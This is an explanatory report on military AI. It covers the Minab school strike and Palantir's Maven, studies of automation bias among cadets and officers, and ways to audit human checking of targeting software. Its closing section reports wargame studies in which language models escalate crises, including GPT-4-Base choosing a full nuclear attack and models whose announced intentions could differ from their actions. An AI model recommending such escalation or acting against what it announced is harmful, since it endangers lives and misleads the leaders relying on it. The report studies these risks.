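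The most carefully documented death toll comes from the monitoring group Airwars. Associated Press reports that Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, 26 school staff and five parents. Airwars estimates that 157 to 168 people were killed and another 95 to 111 injured. Iranian state media gave a figure of 168, which some reports describe as 168 children plus 14 teachers. Associated Press treats 168 as the total, which fits the Airwars count better. Officials cited by Bloomberg counted two missiles and Just Security counted three, while Associated Press could not verify how many hit the school.

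### Conflicting accounts of AI's role

Outsiders can check the physical evidence. The satellite images are commercial, and munitions experts found that photographs of missile fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk, which the US is the only country in the war known to use. But nearly everything public about what happened inside the US headquarters comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may want to shift blame from their own offices.

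In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they called a common human mistake in wartime. Two people briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command (Centcom), which runs operations in the Middle East, had created the target coordinates from outdated information. According to their account, carried in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, the information came from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency declined to comment while the inquiry continued.

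Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry later told Bloomberg that AI had played a larger role. They said some Centcom staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that nothing shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but added that users' understanding of a tool often comes to differ from the contract's terms.

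In July, CNN cited sources who said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but that senior commanders bypassed them. They did so for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets, according to the text of the report carried by the local broadcaster KEYT.

| Account | Who gave it | The software's part |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, March | Unnamed officials | Unlikely to have caused the error |
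| Los Angeles Times, from Bloomberg | Unnamed officials involved in the inquiry | Some staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence |
| KEYT and The New Arab, from CNN | Unnamed sources | Warnings appeared, and commanders bypassed them |
| Palantir's statement | A company spokesperson | No evidence of a software fault |

These accounts can all be true. The alerts may have been in one program while the staff who trusted Maven worked in another and saw no warning. Or the alerts may have shown only that a record was old, while staff expected Maven to detect conflicts between a record and recent images. Both explanations are guesses, and the remedy depends partly on which is right. Better software could help if staff saw no warning, but if commanders saw warnings and went ahead, they could bypass a better warning too.

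An official record had misidentified the school building years before anyone loaded that record into Maven. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that none of the reporting establishes that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had proposed the target, mistaking it for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away. Just Security cites the bombing as an earlier case of relying on old records, because the United States reportedly used an outdated map.

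The checks also failed. Officials compared the location with databases that should have shown an embassy there, but those databases still listed the address the Chinese had left in 1996. An intelligence officer who doubted the location telephoned colleagues before the bombing, but nobody stopped it.

In both cases, someone in the US government had the correct information, but it was missing from the records planners used. American diplomats had visited the new embassy, and an analyst had written about the changes at Minab. Planners in 1999 had the wrong location for the building they wanted to hit, while those at Minab had the right location but were wrong about how it was used. The Minab mistake should have been easier to catch, because a recent image would have shown a playground, whereas an embassy can look like any other office building from above.

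The Belgrade case also suggests that haste and volume don't fully explain such errors. CIA director George Tenet later told Congress that it was the only target his agency had nominated in the campaign. A few people handling one target, without modern AI, still made a similar error.

### What AI changed

AI did not create the bad record at Minab, and no public evidence shows that planners working without Maven would have spared the school. But AI may still have made such an error more likely to lead to a strike.

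Volume is part of the reason. Suppose a fraction *d* of military sites change their use each year. If nobody has checked a record for *t* years, then

chance that the record is wrong = 1 − (1 − *d*)ᵗ.

If one site in 200 changes each year, a record has a 0.5% chance of being wrong a year after it was last checked, and about a 5% chance after ten years. A list of 20 targets with ten-year-old records would contain about one error, while a list of 1,000 would contain about 49. Many of those 49 sites would be empty sheds or private warehouses, but some could be schools. Software that lets a headquarters prepare 1,000 targets at once therefore makes old records more dangerous, even if it adds no errors.

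Striking quickly leaves less time for someone to check each target against a recent image. Suppose checking a site takes two hours. Forty analysts working ten-hour days would need five days to check 1,000 targets. A commander who can't wait that long could still have them spend one day checking the 200 sites that have the oldest records or are closest to homes. Checking before striking works well for fixed sites, because a base that has stood for decades will still be there next week, while a mobile missile launcher may have moved. The first day's strikes hit so many sites in order to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and planners would have had to weigh that aim against the risk of hitting sites they had not rechecked.

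The effect most specific to AI would be that staff come to expect stored records to be current. Staff who use a paper list know it is only as current as the date on its cover. Maven shows a site's record on the same screen as current feeds, so an old classification may look as recent as the data around it. Just Security warns that software could have "laundered" the old error into the strike plan with false confidence. This is plausible and fits what officials told Bloomberg, but the evidence is thin. Nobody has published how many staff assumed the records were current, or whether anyone who handled the Minab site did.

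AI could also have prevented the strike. The change-detection software that armed forces use for warning can compare a site's latest image with the one on which its record is based. At Minab, it could have detected a new wall, new entrances and a painted playground. CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab, say that a surveillance tool did detect the changes but that the findings never reached the database. The missing piece may have been an ordinary connection between the two systems, and a person assigned to act on the findings.

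### Cuts to civilian-protection staff

The Pentagon once had people whose job included looking for such mistakes. After the 2021 Kabul drone strike, the Biden administration built up teams to reduce civilian harm. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes the strategy launched in 2022, which called for mapping where civilians were before an attack and analysing the risks to them in depth.

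The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the combined staff of several teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, according to the Los Angeles Times. Centcom's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine in recent years, although no rule required them. Officials blamed the staff cuts and a decision to leave the group out of planning.

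The cuts also affected the no-strike list, the Pentagon's list of protected sites such as hospitals, schools and mosques. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the cuts had stopped the center's work on updating the list. He said people at the Pentagon already knew it was out of date while he worked there. A school could therefore be missing from the no-strike list and still appear as a military site in the target database.

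Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced total civilian casualties over the previous year. Officials who spoke to Bloomberg, however, said it was unclear whether a review would have raised questions about Minab. A reviewer who looked only at the military's own records would probably have found nothing. One who mapped the neighbourhood from public sources, as the strategy intended, would have had a good chance of finding the school, which was visible online and in commercial images. But a team of ten could not have done this for 1,000 targets in a few days, so it would have needed more time, better tools or a shorter list.

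### The inquiries

In March, Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a senior officer from outside Centcom, according to Fox News. Officials say it has been nearly finished for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers wanted to delay publication until at least after the elections. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing. On 22 November, after the elections, 72news.ru (2026), a Russian site relaying an article in *The Atlantic*, reported that the Pentagon had still not named the causes of the strike.

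Members of Congress have tried to force the report's release. Senators sought to withhold Hegseth's travel funds, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to a committee within 30 days of its completion, but would not require the committee to publish it. After the Kabul strike, by comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

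A UN fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the non-binding finding covers Minab and a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people. The mission also concluded that the failure to verify the school's status "went beyond negligence".

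Just Security, writing before CNN's July report, was more cautious about criminal liability. It argued that a strike based on such an old record is hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, but that a war crime requires intent and knowledge. It considered commanders unlikely to be liable unless someone had specifically warned them about the misclassification. The warnings CNN describes strengthen the case against the commanders, but they were about the age of the records and did not identify the building as a school.

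The White House rejected the UN report. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* quotes White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly as saying that the UN Human Rights Council has "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran has committed war crimes in the conflict. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, although Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

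### Changes to Maven and how to test them

Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays a September Bloomberg report. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Centcom has also added more open-source intelligence and tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new tools had already caught some anomalies.

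They caught some errors, which is encouraging, but outsiders can't judge the result without knowing how many they missed. Testers could find out by planting known cases. They could take 200 former military sites that now have a civilian use, restore their old classifications in a copy of the database, and mix them with 2,000 sites that are still military. They would then measure the software's recall on the 200 and its false-alarm rate on the 2,000. The planted cases should include conversions less obvious than a painted playground, such as a barracks that now houses refugees.

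The errors in a real target list aren't known in advance, but a second, independent review makes it possible to estimate how many remain undiscovered. Suppose the software finds 30 wrong records, a human team working separately finds 20, and 12 of these are the same records. The software caught 12 of the team's 20, or 60%, so its 30 finds are probably about 60% of all the errors, which puts the total at about 50. Together the two reviews found 38, leaving about 12 undiscovered. If the software and the team tend to miss the same kind of site, the true number is higher.

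Commanders also have to act on the flags. If the software flags 90% of wrong records but commanders act on only half of those flags, it stops 45% of the mistakes. Centcom could record every flag that a commander overrides, with the reason and the commander's name, and have someone outside the operation review a sample. If too many flags were false, commanders would override them routinely. On a list of 1,000 targets with ten wrong records, a tool that finds eight of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would raise about 58 flags, 50 of them false. Checking 58 sites at two hours each would take 40 analysts about three hours, which even a hurried command has time for.

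Flags should lead to a closer look, not automatic removal, because an enemy who learns that play markings protect a building can paint them on a barracks. The closer look needs new evidence. A language model that rereads the old reports may find a contradiction between them, but it can't discover a school that none of them mentions.

Corrections also have to reach the database. The Yeshiva World reports that Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative records by itself. This limit makes sense because a false correction could put a hospital on the target list. But if an analyst removes a school from one strike plan and nobody changes the source record, another headquarters may load the same error next year. The Pentagon could measure how many days pass between the first report of a change and the corrected entry. At Minab, the record was still uncorrected about seven years after the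 analyst's note.

Brian Hudson, in *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), faults the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. Commanders would object that a general pause gives the enemy time to recover. A narrower rule would suspend only strikes on fixed sites whose records are as old as the faulty one behind the school strike, until someone has compared each record with a recent image of the site. US forces struck thousands more targets after the school, and the Pentagon has not disclosed how many of those targets’ records anyone rechecked first.

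## Do people check what the system tells them?

In experiments, people sometimes abandon a right answer when software gives a different one, though US cadets do so less than civilians of the same age. People also reject good advice from software. The published experiments use short, artificial tasks, so they don't show how carefully an analyst checks a detection after reviewing hundreds of others on a night shift.

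### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias is relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong output, for example by approving a strike on a timber lorry that the detector has labelled as a launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. For example, an analyst might look straight at a launcher under a net and not notice it because the detector has not marked it.

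Analysts miss some events simply because they watch only flagged clips and never see the rest of the video. Training them to be more sceptical won't prevent these omissions.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject an algorithm's advice when it is right or more reliable than the alternative. An analyst who has seen the detector mislabel a tractor may later dismiss a correct "launcher" label.

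An analyst who agrees with the software isn't necessarily biased. If a detector is right about 95% of vehicles in clear desert video and an analyst is right about 80%, the analyst will usually make the result worse by overruling the detector. We can't tell whether someone relies on a system too much without knowing how accurate both the person and the system are at that task.

Two military disasters roughly illustrate both errors. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three airmen aboard. The Patriot system had misidentified the aircraft as enemy missiles. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in the automated aid. Established practice made it worse, because units left the system on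 its automated settings by default, so the crews' trust in it was partly a result of policy.

The crew of the USS *Vincennes* trusted their system too little in 1988, when, according to Kahn and colleagues, they rejected Aegis's correct identification of an Iranian airliner. This account may make the decision sound more deliberate than it was. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's computers had recorded the aircraft climbing steadily while crew members were reporting a descent. The crew may have misread their displays in a panic rather than weighed the output and rejected it. In either case, they fired on the airliner even though the ship's systems held the correct information.

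General advice to trust the software less might have saved the airmen in 2003, while the opposite advice might have saved the airliner's passengers. Neither would be safe for both crews, who needed to know when their own system was likely to be wrong.

### Why better software can be harder to check

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. One likely reason is that they get less practice at catching mistakes. An analyst who checks 200 detections a day from a detector that is wrong 10% of the time will see about 20 mistakes a day. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the analyst will see about one every five days, and nearly every check will seem like wasted effort.

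The remaining mistakes may also look more convincing. Developers can most easily fix the errors that users notice and report, such as tractors labelled as howitzers. Errors caused by good decoys and unfamiliar vehicles are more likely to persist after each update. Kahn and colleagues note that current AI systems often err by producing plausible but false output, which is harder to catch than an obvious failure.

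These effects can cancel an improvement in the software, as some invented figures show.

| Detections that are wrong | Errors the analyst catches | Errors that get through, per 1,000 detections |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 20 |
| 3% | 20% | 24 |
| 1% | 5% | about 10 |

When the detector's error rate falls from 10% to 3%, slightly more errors reach the commander because the analyst has stopped looking closely. At 1%, fewer errors reach the commander than at 10%, but the analyst contributes almost nothing to that result. A headquarters might still count the analyst as a safeguard when deciding how much to rely on the detector.

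### People with a little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on this question in a national security setting. They surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by a few features, practised on five pictures, and then identified ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each.

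After giving a first answer, a participant usually received advice from a "team member". This was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still being tested. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. The participant could then keep the first answer or change it.

The researchers also scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of changing their answer after an AI advised them. The chance rose to 25% for people with a modest background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. Someone with a little knowledge may know that AI can recognise aircraft but not know when it fails.

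The result is based on how often people changed their answers, whether from wrong to right or from right to wrong. It therefore shows that people with a modest background relied on the advice more, but not that they made more mistakes. The top of the scale also contained few real experts, since only 25 people got full marks on both knowledge questions.

A more basic problem is that the participants found the task very hard. They got an average of 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, or 53%, when guessing would have given 50%. People who know they are guessing can reasonably defer to an algorithm that has undergone "extensive testing". Participants changed their answers about one percentage point less often for each extra practice picture they got right.

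### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The test for automation bias used only the five easier pictures, in which participants could check the advice against visible features. Cadets changed their answer to match wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. The paper's statistical model estimates the same error at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. These figures are about twice as high because the two sets of percentages are shares of different totals.

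| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Total trials reported | 1,592 | 516 |
| Trials in which people switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 143 | 20 |
| Share of the total | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Trials with wrong advice, if these were half the total | about 796 | about 258 |
| Share of trials with wrong advice | about 18% | about 8% |
| Model's estimate | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The totals in the first row match the number of easier trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. In the public sample, 702 people each did five easier trials and received AI advice in about 45% of them, or about 1,580 trials. The same calculation for the cadets gives about 519. The model includes only trials with wrong advice, so its percentages are the right ones for judging how often wrong advice misleads people. It covers 870 trials, somewhat fewer than half the combined total, probably because some participants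 didn't answer all the questions about trust in AI.

Even the model's figures understate the effect of wrong advice on people whose first answer was right. The task had only two possible answers, so wrong advice could not mislead a participant whose first answer was wrong. On the practice pictures, the public sample got 52% right and the cadets 77%. If they did as well on the test pictures, which were easier, wrong advice overturned about a third of the public's right answers and about a tenth of the cadets'.

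Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of trials (45.1% for the public and 44.4% for the cadets), and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. This conclusion is doubtful. If half the trials came with right advice, people would have rejected about 90% of it, which is hard to believe when they accepted so much wrong advice. Most of these participants had probably already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in a first answer. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that the cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, but weak evidence of how often either group rejected right advice.

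It is also unclear why the cadets did better. They knew more about AI than the public sample and scored higher during practice, but neither factor was significant in the statistical model. Military training may have helped, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the groups also differed in other ways. The Army selects its cadets, and all of them attend an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after many people had seen chatbots make confident mistakes.

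Other limits matter more for a headquarters. The participants were cadets, not serving officers, and they risked only a few minutes of their time. They could revise an answer only after receiving advice, so the experiment tested errors of commission (following wrong advice) but not whether people would notice an aircraft that the software had missed.

### Serving officers and soldiers

How much serving officers say they trust AI is easier to measure than how they use it. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, asking them to rate AI systems in nine randomly generated scenarios from a large war. The scenarios varied features such as the system's purpose, precision and autonomy.

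Officers' average trust in systems that collect intelligence was 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, higher than their trust in systems that carry out strikes. They rated their trust in the most precise systems 0.11 higher than in moderately precise ones. They also trusted systems more when those systems left people some control and came under international regulation. These preferences are sensible, but if more trust means lighter checking, officers may check least during intelligence collection, when a wrong label on a vehicle first enters the record.

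However, trust doesn't reliably predict behaviour, and an officer's scepticism offers no protection if he approves a technology anyway. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that officers may approve technologies they don't trust.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports a more realistic test, in which researchers ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a close replica of an AI system for military targeting. The study's abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Adding explanations to the interface reduced the aversion and, according to the researchers, led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

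This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically obey a targeting system, but weaker evidence that they reject good advice. A commenter on the blog post describes the experiments as comparing recommendations from AI with those from human analysts. If so, preferring the human analyst is a mistake only when the AI is at least as reliable. A commander may also want extra caution before a strike that could kill many civilians.

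Another commenter asked whether the participants acted differently because they knew researchers were studying them, and contrasted the result with the reported 20-second Lavender reviews. Both accounts could be accurate, because participants in an experiment have no queue of targets to clear and no superior asking for more.

Simulations by the Australian Army Research Centre also suggest that people may disregard an AI tool's data entirely. Its researchers put participants in realistic scenarios involving lethal force and recorded their choices. The researchers call for more study of when people believe such a tool, which seems a better question than whether people trust AI in general.

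Text from language models may be harder to check than a box drawn around a vehicle in an image. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) cites research from the Wharton business school in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results. It also quotes Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, as saying that the models' uniform style "washes away signals about who the author is". An analyst who knows that one source exaggerates and another is cautious may no longer be able to tell them apart in a summary.

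Smaller staffs would make checking harder still. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a trial at the US Army's staff college that compared a traditional staff of 14 students with two students using AI agents for the same planning step. If two people produce as much as 14, each has seven times as much work to check. The smaller team saves staff only if its output needs little checking or the two people have time to check it.

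### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Training is the usual recommendation, and official commitments on military AI already call for it. The West Point study is encouraging but can't show that training caused the difference. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a short introduction to AI may make complete beginners rely on it more, though the curve compares different people rather than following the same people through a course. An armed force could cheaply settle whether training helps by training a randomly chosen half of a class, then testing everyone with a mixture of right and wrong advice.

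Such training would probably work better if it covered the mistakes of the system the students will use. Knowing that neural networks can fail is of limited use to analysts, but if they know, for example, that their detector often confuses launchers with timber lorries when there is snow on the ground, they can check those labels.

Showing uncertainty can change what people do, but not always for the better. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and in real life it would be sensible to prefer the tested system. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An exaggerated claim from a vendor might influence the cadets in the same way. Badly calibrated confidence scores from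 a detector could also mislead analysts.

Explanations carry a similar risk. In the Israeli experiments, explanations made people more willing to accept AI recommendations, which is an improvement if the recommendations are good. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs get users to engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. An interface that opens the original video beside the label would fit these findings better than a paragraph explaining the software's confidence in the label. Developers should also report separately how an explanation changes acceptance of right and wrong recommendations, because a rise in overall acceptance could come from either.

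Asking people for their own judgement before showing them the software's answer might help, because someone who has already decided that a vehicle is a lorry has something to compare with that answer. Both aircraft experiments used this order, but neither included a group that saw the advice first, so they can't show whether the order helped. They do suggest that wrong advice misleads some people even when they have made their own judgement first. Maven's users might do worse, because they normally see the detector's box as soon as they see the vehicle.

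Hiding the detector's labels until analysts have given their own answers takes extra time, and people who have committed to an answer may refuse a good correction. A headquarters could limit both problems by hiding the labels on only a small sample of clips, perhaps one in 20. Analysts would keep some practice at finding vehicles unaided, and supervisors could compare their findings with the detector's. The sample would include clips in which the detector had found nothing, so the comparison would also reveal some of the vehicles it had missed.

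Planting errors would be the most direct way to measure checking. Airport security uses this method, with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. A headquarters could insert known false detections into an analyst's queue and count how many the analyst rejects. If one detection in 50 is planted and an analyst reviews 500 a day, the analyst will see 50 planted errors in five days. If the analyst rejects 30 of them, the true catch rate is probably between 46% and 72%, which is precise enough to show that a third or more of the planted errors might be getting through.

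The planted errors have to resemble the system's real mistakes, or the test will only show that analysts can spot absurd ones. The test should also include correct detections that look odd, since an analyst could catch every planted error by rejecting everything. The software must remove each planted error as soon as the analyst has answered, before it can reach a map or a target list. Neither aircraft experiment tested this remedy, so the case for using it in military work rests mostly on reasoning. But unlike a training course, it measures how well analysts catch errors, even if it doesn't improve their performance.

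More time also helps only if the analyst has other evidence to check. An analyst who gets three minutes instead of 20 seconds can look at radar data or an older image, but without such evidence will spend the extra time looking at the same ambiguous picture. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often on the harder pictures, but these combined shorter viewing times with hidden features, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

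### What an approval shows

A log of approvals doesn't show whether anybody checked the system's output, because an approval given without checking looks the same as one from an officer who spent an hour on the evidence. The Modern War Institute uses the phrase "accept-and-forget thinking" for leaders who take a system's output as correct and move on without checking it.

Approval rates also can't show whether people check a system's recommendations. Suppose ten of a system's 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A perfect checker approves 990, and someone who never looks approves all 1,000. A supervisor who doesn't know how many were wrong can't tell which approval rate is better. A reviewer who rejects 100 at random would look more diligent than the perfect checker, but would on average stop only one of the ten errors and reject 99 good recommendations.

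The number of people who signed off can be misleading when they all relied on the same evidence, such as the outdated record at Minab. A useful check needs a source that could contradict the software, such as a recent image or a report from someone who has been to the site.

A commander who wants to know whether people are checking needs records, including which sources each reviewer opened, how long the review took, how many errors planted as tests the reviewer caught, and how often a second reviewer who can't see the first decision agrees with it. If catch rates fall late in a shift or when the queue grows, the commander can shorten shifts or send reviewers items more slowly. If catch rates are always low, the headquarters should judge the system by its software's error rate alone, because the approval step adds very little.

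## Does faster warning give leaders more time or less?

Faster warning gives leaders more time if they spend the extra hours checking it, and less if it leads them to make moves the other side can see. Nobody has measured which happens more often. The evidence consists of arguments, two well-known false alarms from before modern AI, and games in which language models play heads of state.

### Where the extra time comes from

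Software may be able to find an attack in sensor data sooner than people can. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for the think tank Chatham House, Messmer (2025) argues that AI in nuclear early-warning systems could give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate.

How much time faster warning could add depends on how long the threat takes to arrive. A nuclear missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents. If a country needs four minutes to process the first satellite signals and three minutes to send out an order, its leaders have 23 minutes to check the warning and decide. Software that does the processing in one minute would give them 26. The gain could be much larger with a troop build-up. If software saves three days, as in the earlier car park example, diplomats might have seven days before an attack instead of four.

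An attacker can cancel out that extra time by using AI to act faster. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, says that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to speed up their decisions and act before an adversary can, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If AI lets an army finish its preparations three days sooner, the defender's diplomats have four days again.

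Messmer also warns that a neural network might report an attack when there is none, and that officers might lack the time or information to challenge it. There is little data from nuclear crises to train on, so a model trained on other crises could be wrong about a nuclear one. If officers need five minutes to work out why the network raised an alarm, they lose more time than the network saved them.

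### When a precaution makes the crisis worse

Even a correct alert can lead to trouble if leaders respond before they understand it, Dennis Phua argues in *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Software can flag unusual activity in seconds, but leaders still have to judge intentions and consult allies. They usually need less confidence to take a precaution than to say what a movement means, so they may take the precaution first.

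The opponent then has to interpret the precaution, and may read extra surveillance as a search for targets or talks with allies as the start of a hostile coalition. Soon each side may be reacting to the other's reactions. Phua's example of an ambiguous warning is China's exercise around Taiwan in May 2024, which could have been a political message, coercion or preparation for conflict. He does not claim AI played a part in it.

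The rule for deciding when mediation is worthwhile also helps compare these two arguments. A precaution is worthwhile when the probability of attack times the loss the precaution would prevent exceeds the loss it would cause.

The alerts in the introduction's example are right 7.4% of the time. If a precaution costs 5 and would avert a loss of 100 when the alert is right, its expected benefit is 7.4, so leaders should act. But if the opponent can see the precaution, and it adds an expected loss of 3 by raising the risk of war, the total rises to 8. That is more than the expected benefit, so leaders should not act.

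This calculation assumes that the 7.4% is well calibrated, that the precaution costs the same whether or not an attack comes, and that one scale can measure money, lives and political damage. It also assumes that doing nothing has no effect on the opponent. As an example of how the added cost of 3 could arise, war might cost an unprepared country 300 and a prepared one 200. If the precaution made war 1.5 percentage points more likely, the added cost would be 3 (1.5% of 200).

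With those figures, an increase of just 1.2 points would cancel the benefit of acting, and no intelligence service can estimate a risk that finely. A visible deployment may also deter an attacker, and if it made war one point less likely, it would save 2 instead of adding 3. The answer therefore depends on whether the precaution would frighten or discourage a particular opponent, which an object detector can't determine.

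Leaders can also wait until tomorrow and check the alert against a new satellite image. Imagine 1,000 alerts like this one, of which 74 are real. This check would confirm 90% of the real ones and wrongly confirm 10% of the others.

| Policy | Precautions taken | Attacks prepared for | Average net benefit per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act at once | 1,000 | 74 | −0.6 |
| Act only if the image confirms the alert | about 160 | about 67 | about 5.4 |

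Waiting for the image is by far the best policy here, provided the attack does not come first. It would still be better than doing nothing unless about seven in eight of the real attacks came before the image. The strongest reason to want faster detection is that an alert that comes a day earlier may leave time to check the image before acting. That benefit is lost if the government simply deploys a day earlier.

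### Two false alarms before modern AI

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and did not report an attack. He thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew the system was new and relatively untested. The system had mistaken sunlight and clouds for missiles. Petrov's superiors later reprimanded him for breaking procedure.

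Messmer writes that Petrov saved the world from inadvertent nuclear escalation. He may have, but nobody knows what his superiors would have done with the alarm. Ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing.

Faster processing of the satellite data would not have produced that radar evidence any sooner, because a ground radar can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. Soviet officers would have received the alarm earlier and waited longer without confirmation. Whether that would have been better depends on how calmly they could have waited.

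In January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a rocket off the Norwegian coast that resembled a submarine-launched missile. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides opened the briefcase used to communicate about nuclear launches. Within minutes, the crews could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights, and Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Specialists still disagree about how dangerous the incident was.

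Petrov needed only a few minutes because he already knew enough about the warning system and American strategy to doubt the alarm. The Russians in 1995 needed new evidence, and each minute of radar tracking gave them some. More time would have helped them much less if the radar had shown nothing new.

Neither alarm involved modern AI, and Phua says they do not show that AI will cause similar crises. They are also a biased sample, because both ended well.

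### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested whether a language model advising a government would recommend escalation. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) reported one of the first such experiments. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), five models acted for eight invented nations over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 possible actions. Several models tended to escalate. The most alarming answers came from GPT-4-Base, which OpenAI had not trained to follow human preferences. In one game it chose a full nuclear attack and gave the reason "I just want to have peace in the world." Its answers are weak evidence about the models that governments would buy, which have had such training.

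In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026) says in *AI Arms and Influence* that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes the original study as making a weaker claim, that model responses "can be more aggressive" and change significantly with the scenario.

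Payne's own study used newer models and much longer games. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both players moved at the same time. Their options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and Payne gave each one a hidden score, with all-out war at 1,000. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one and informed only that player that it was an accident.

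The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level. It counts both sides when a model played a copy of itself.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

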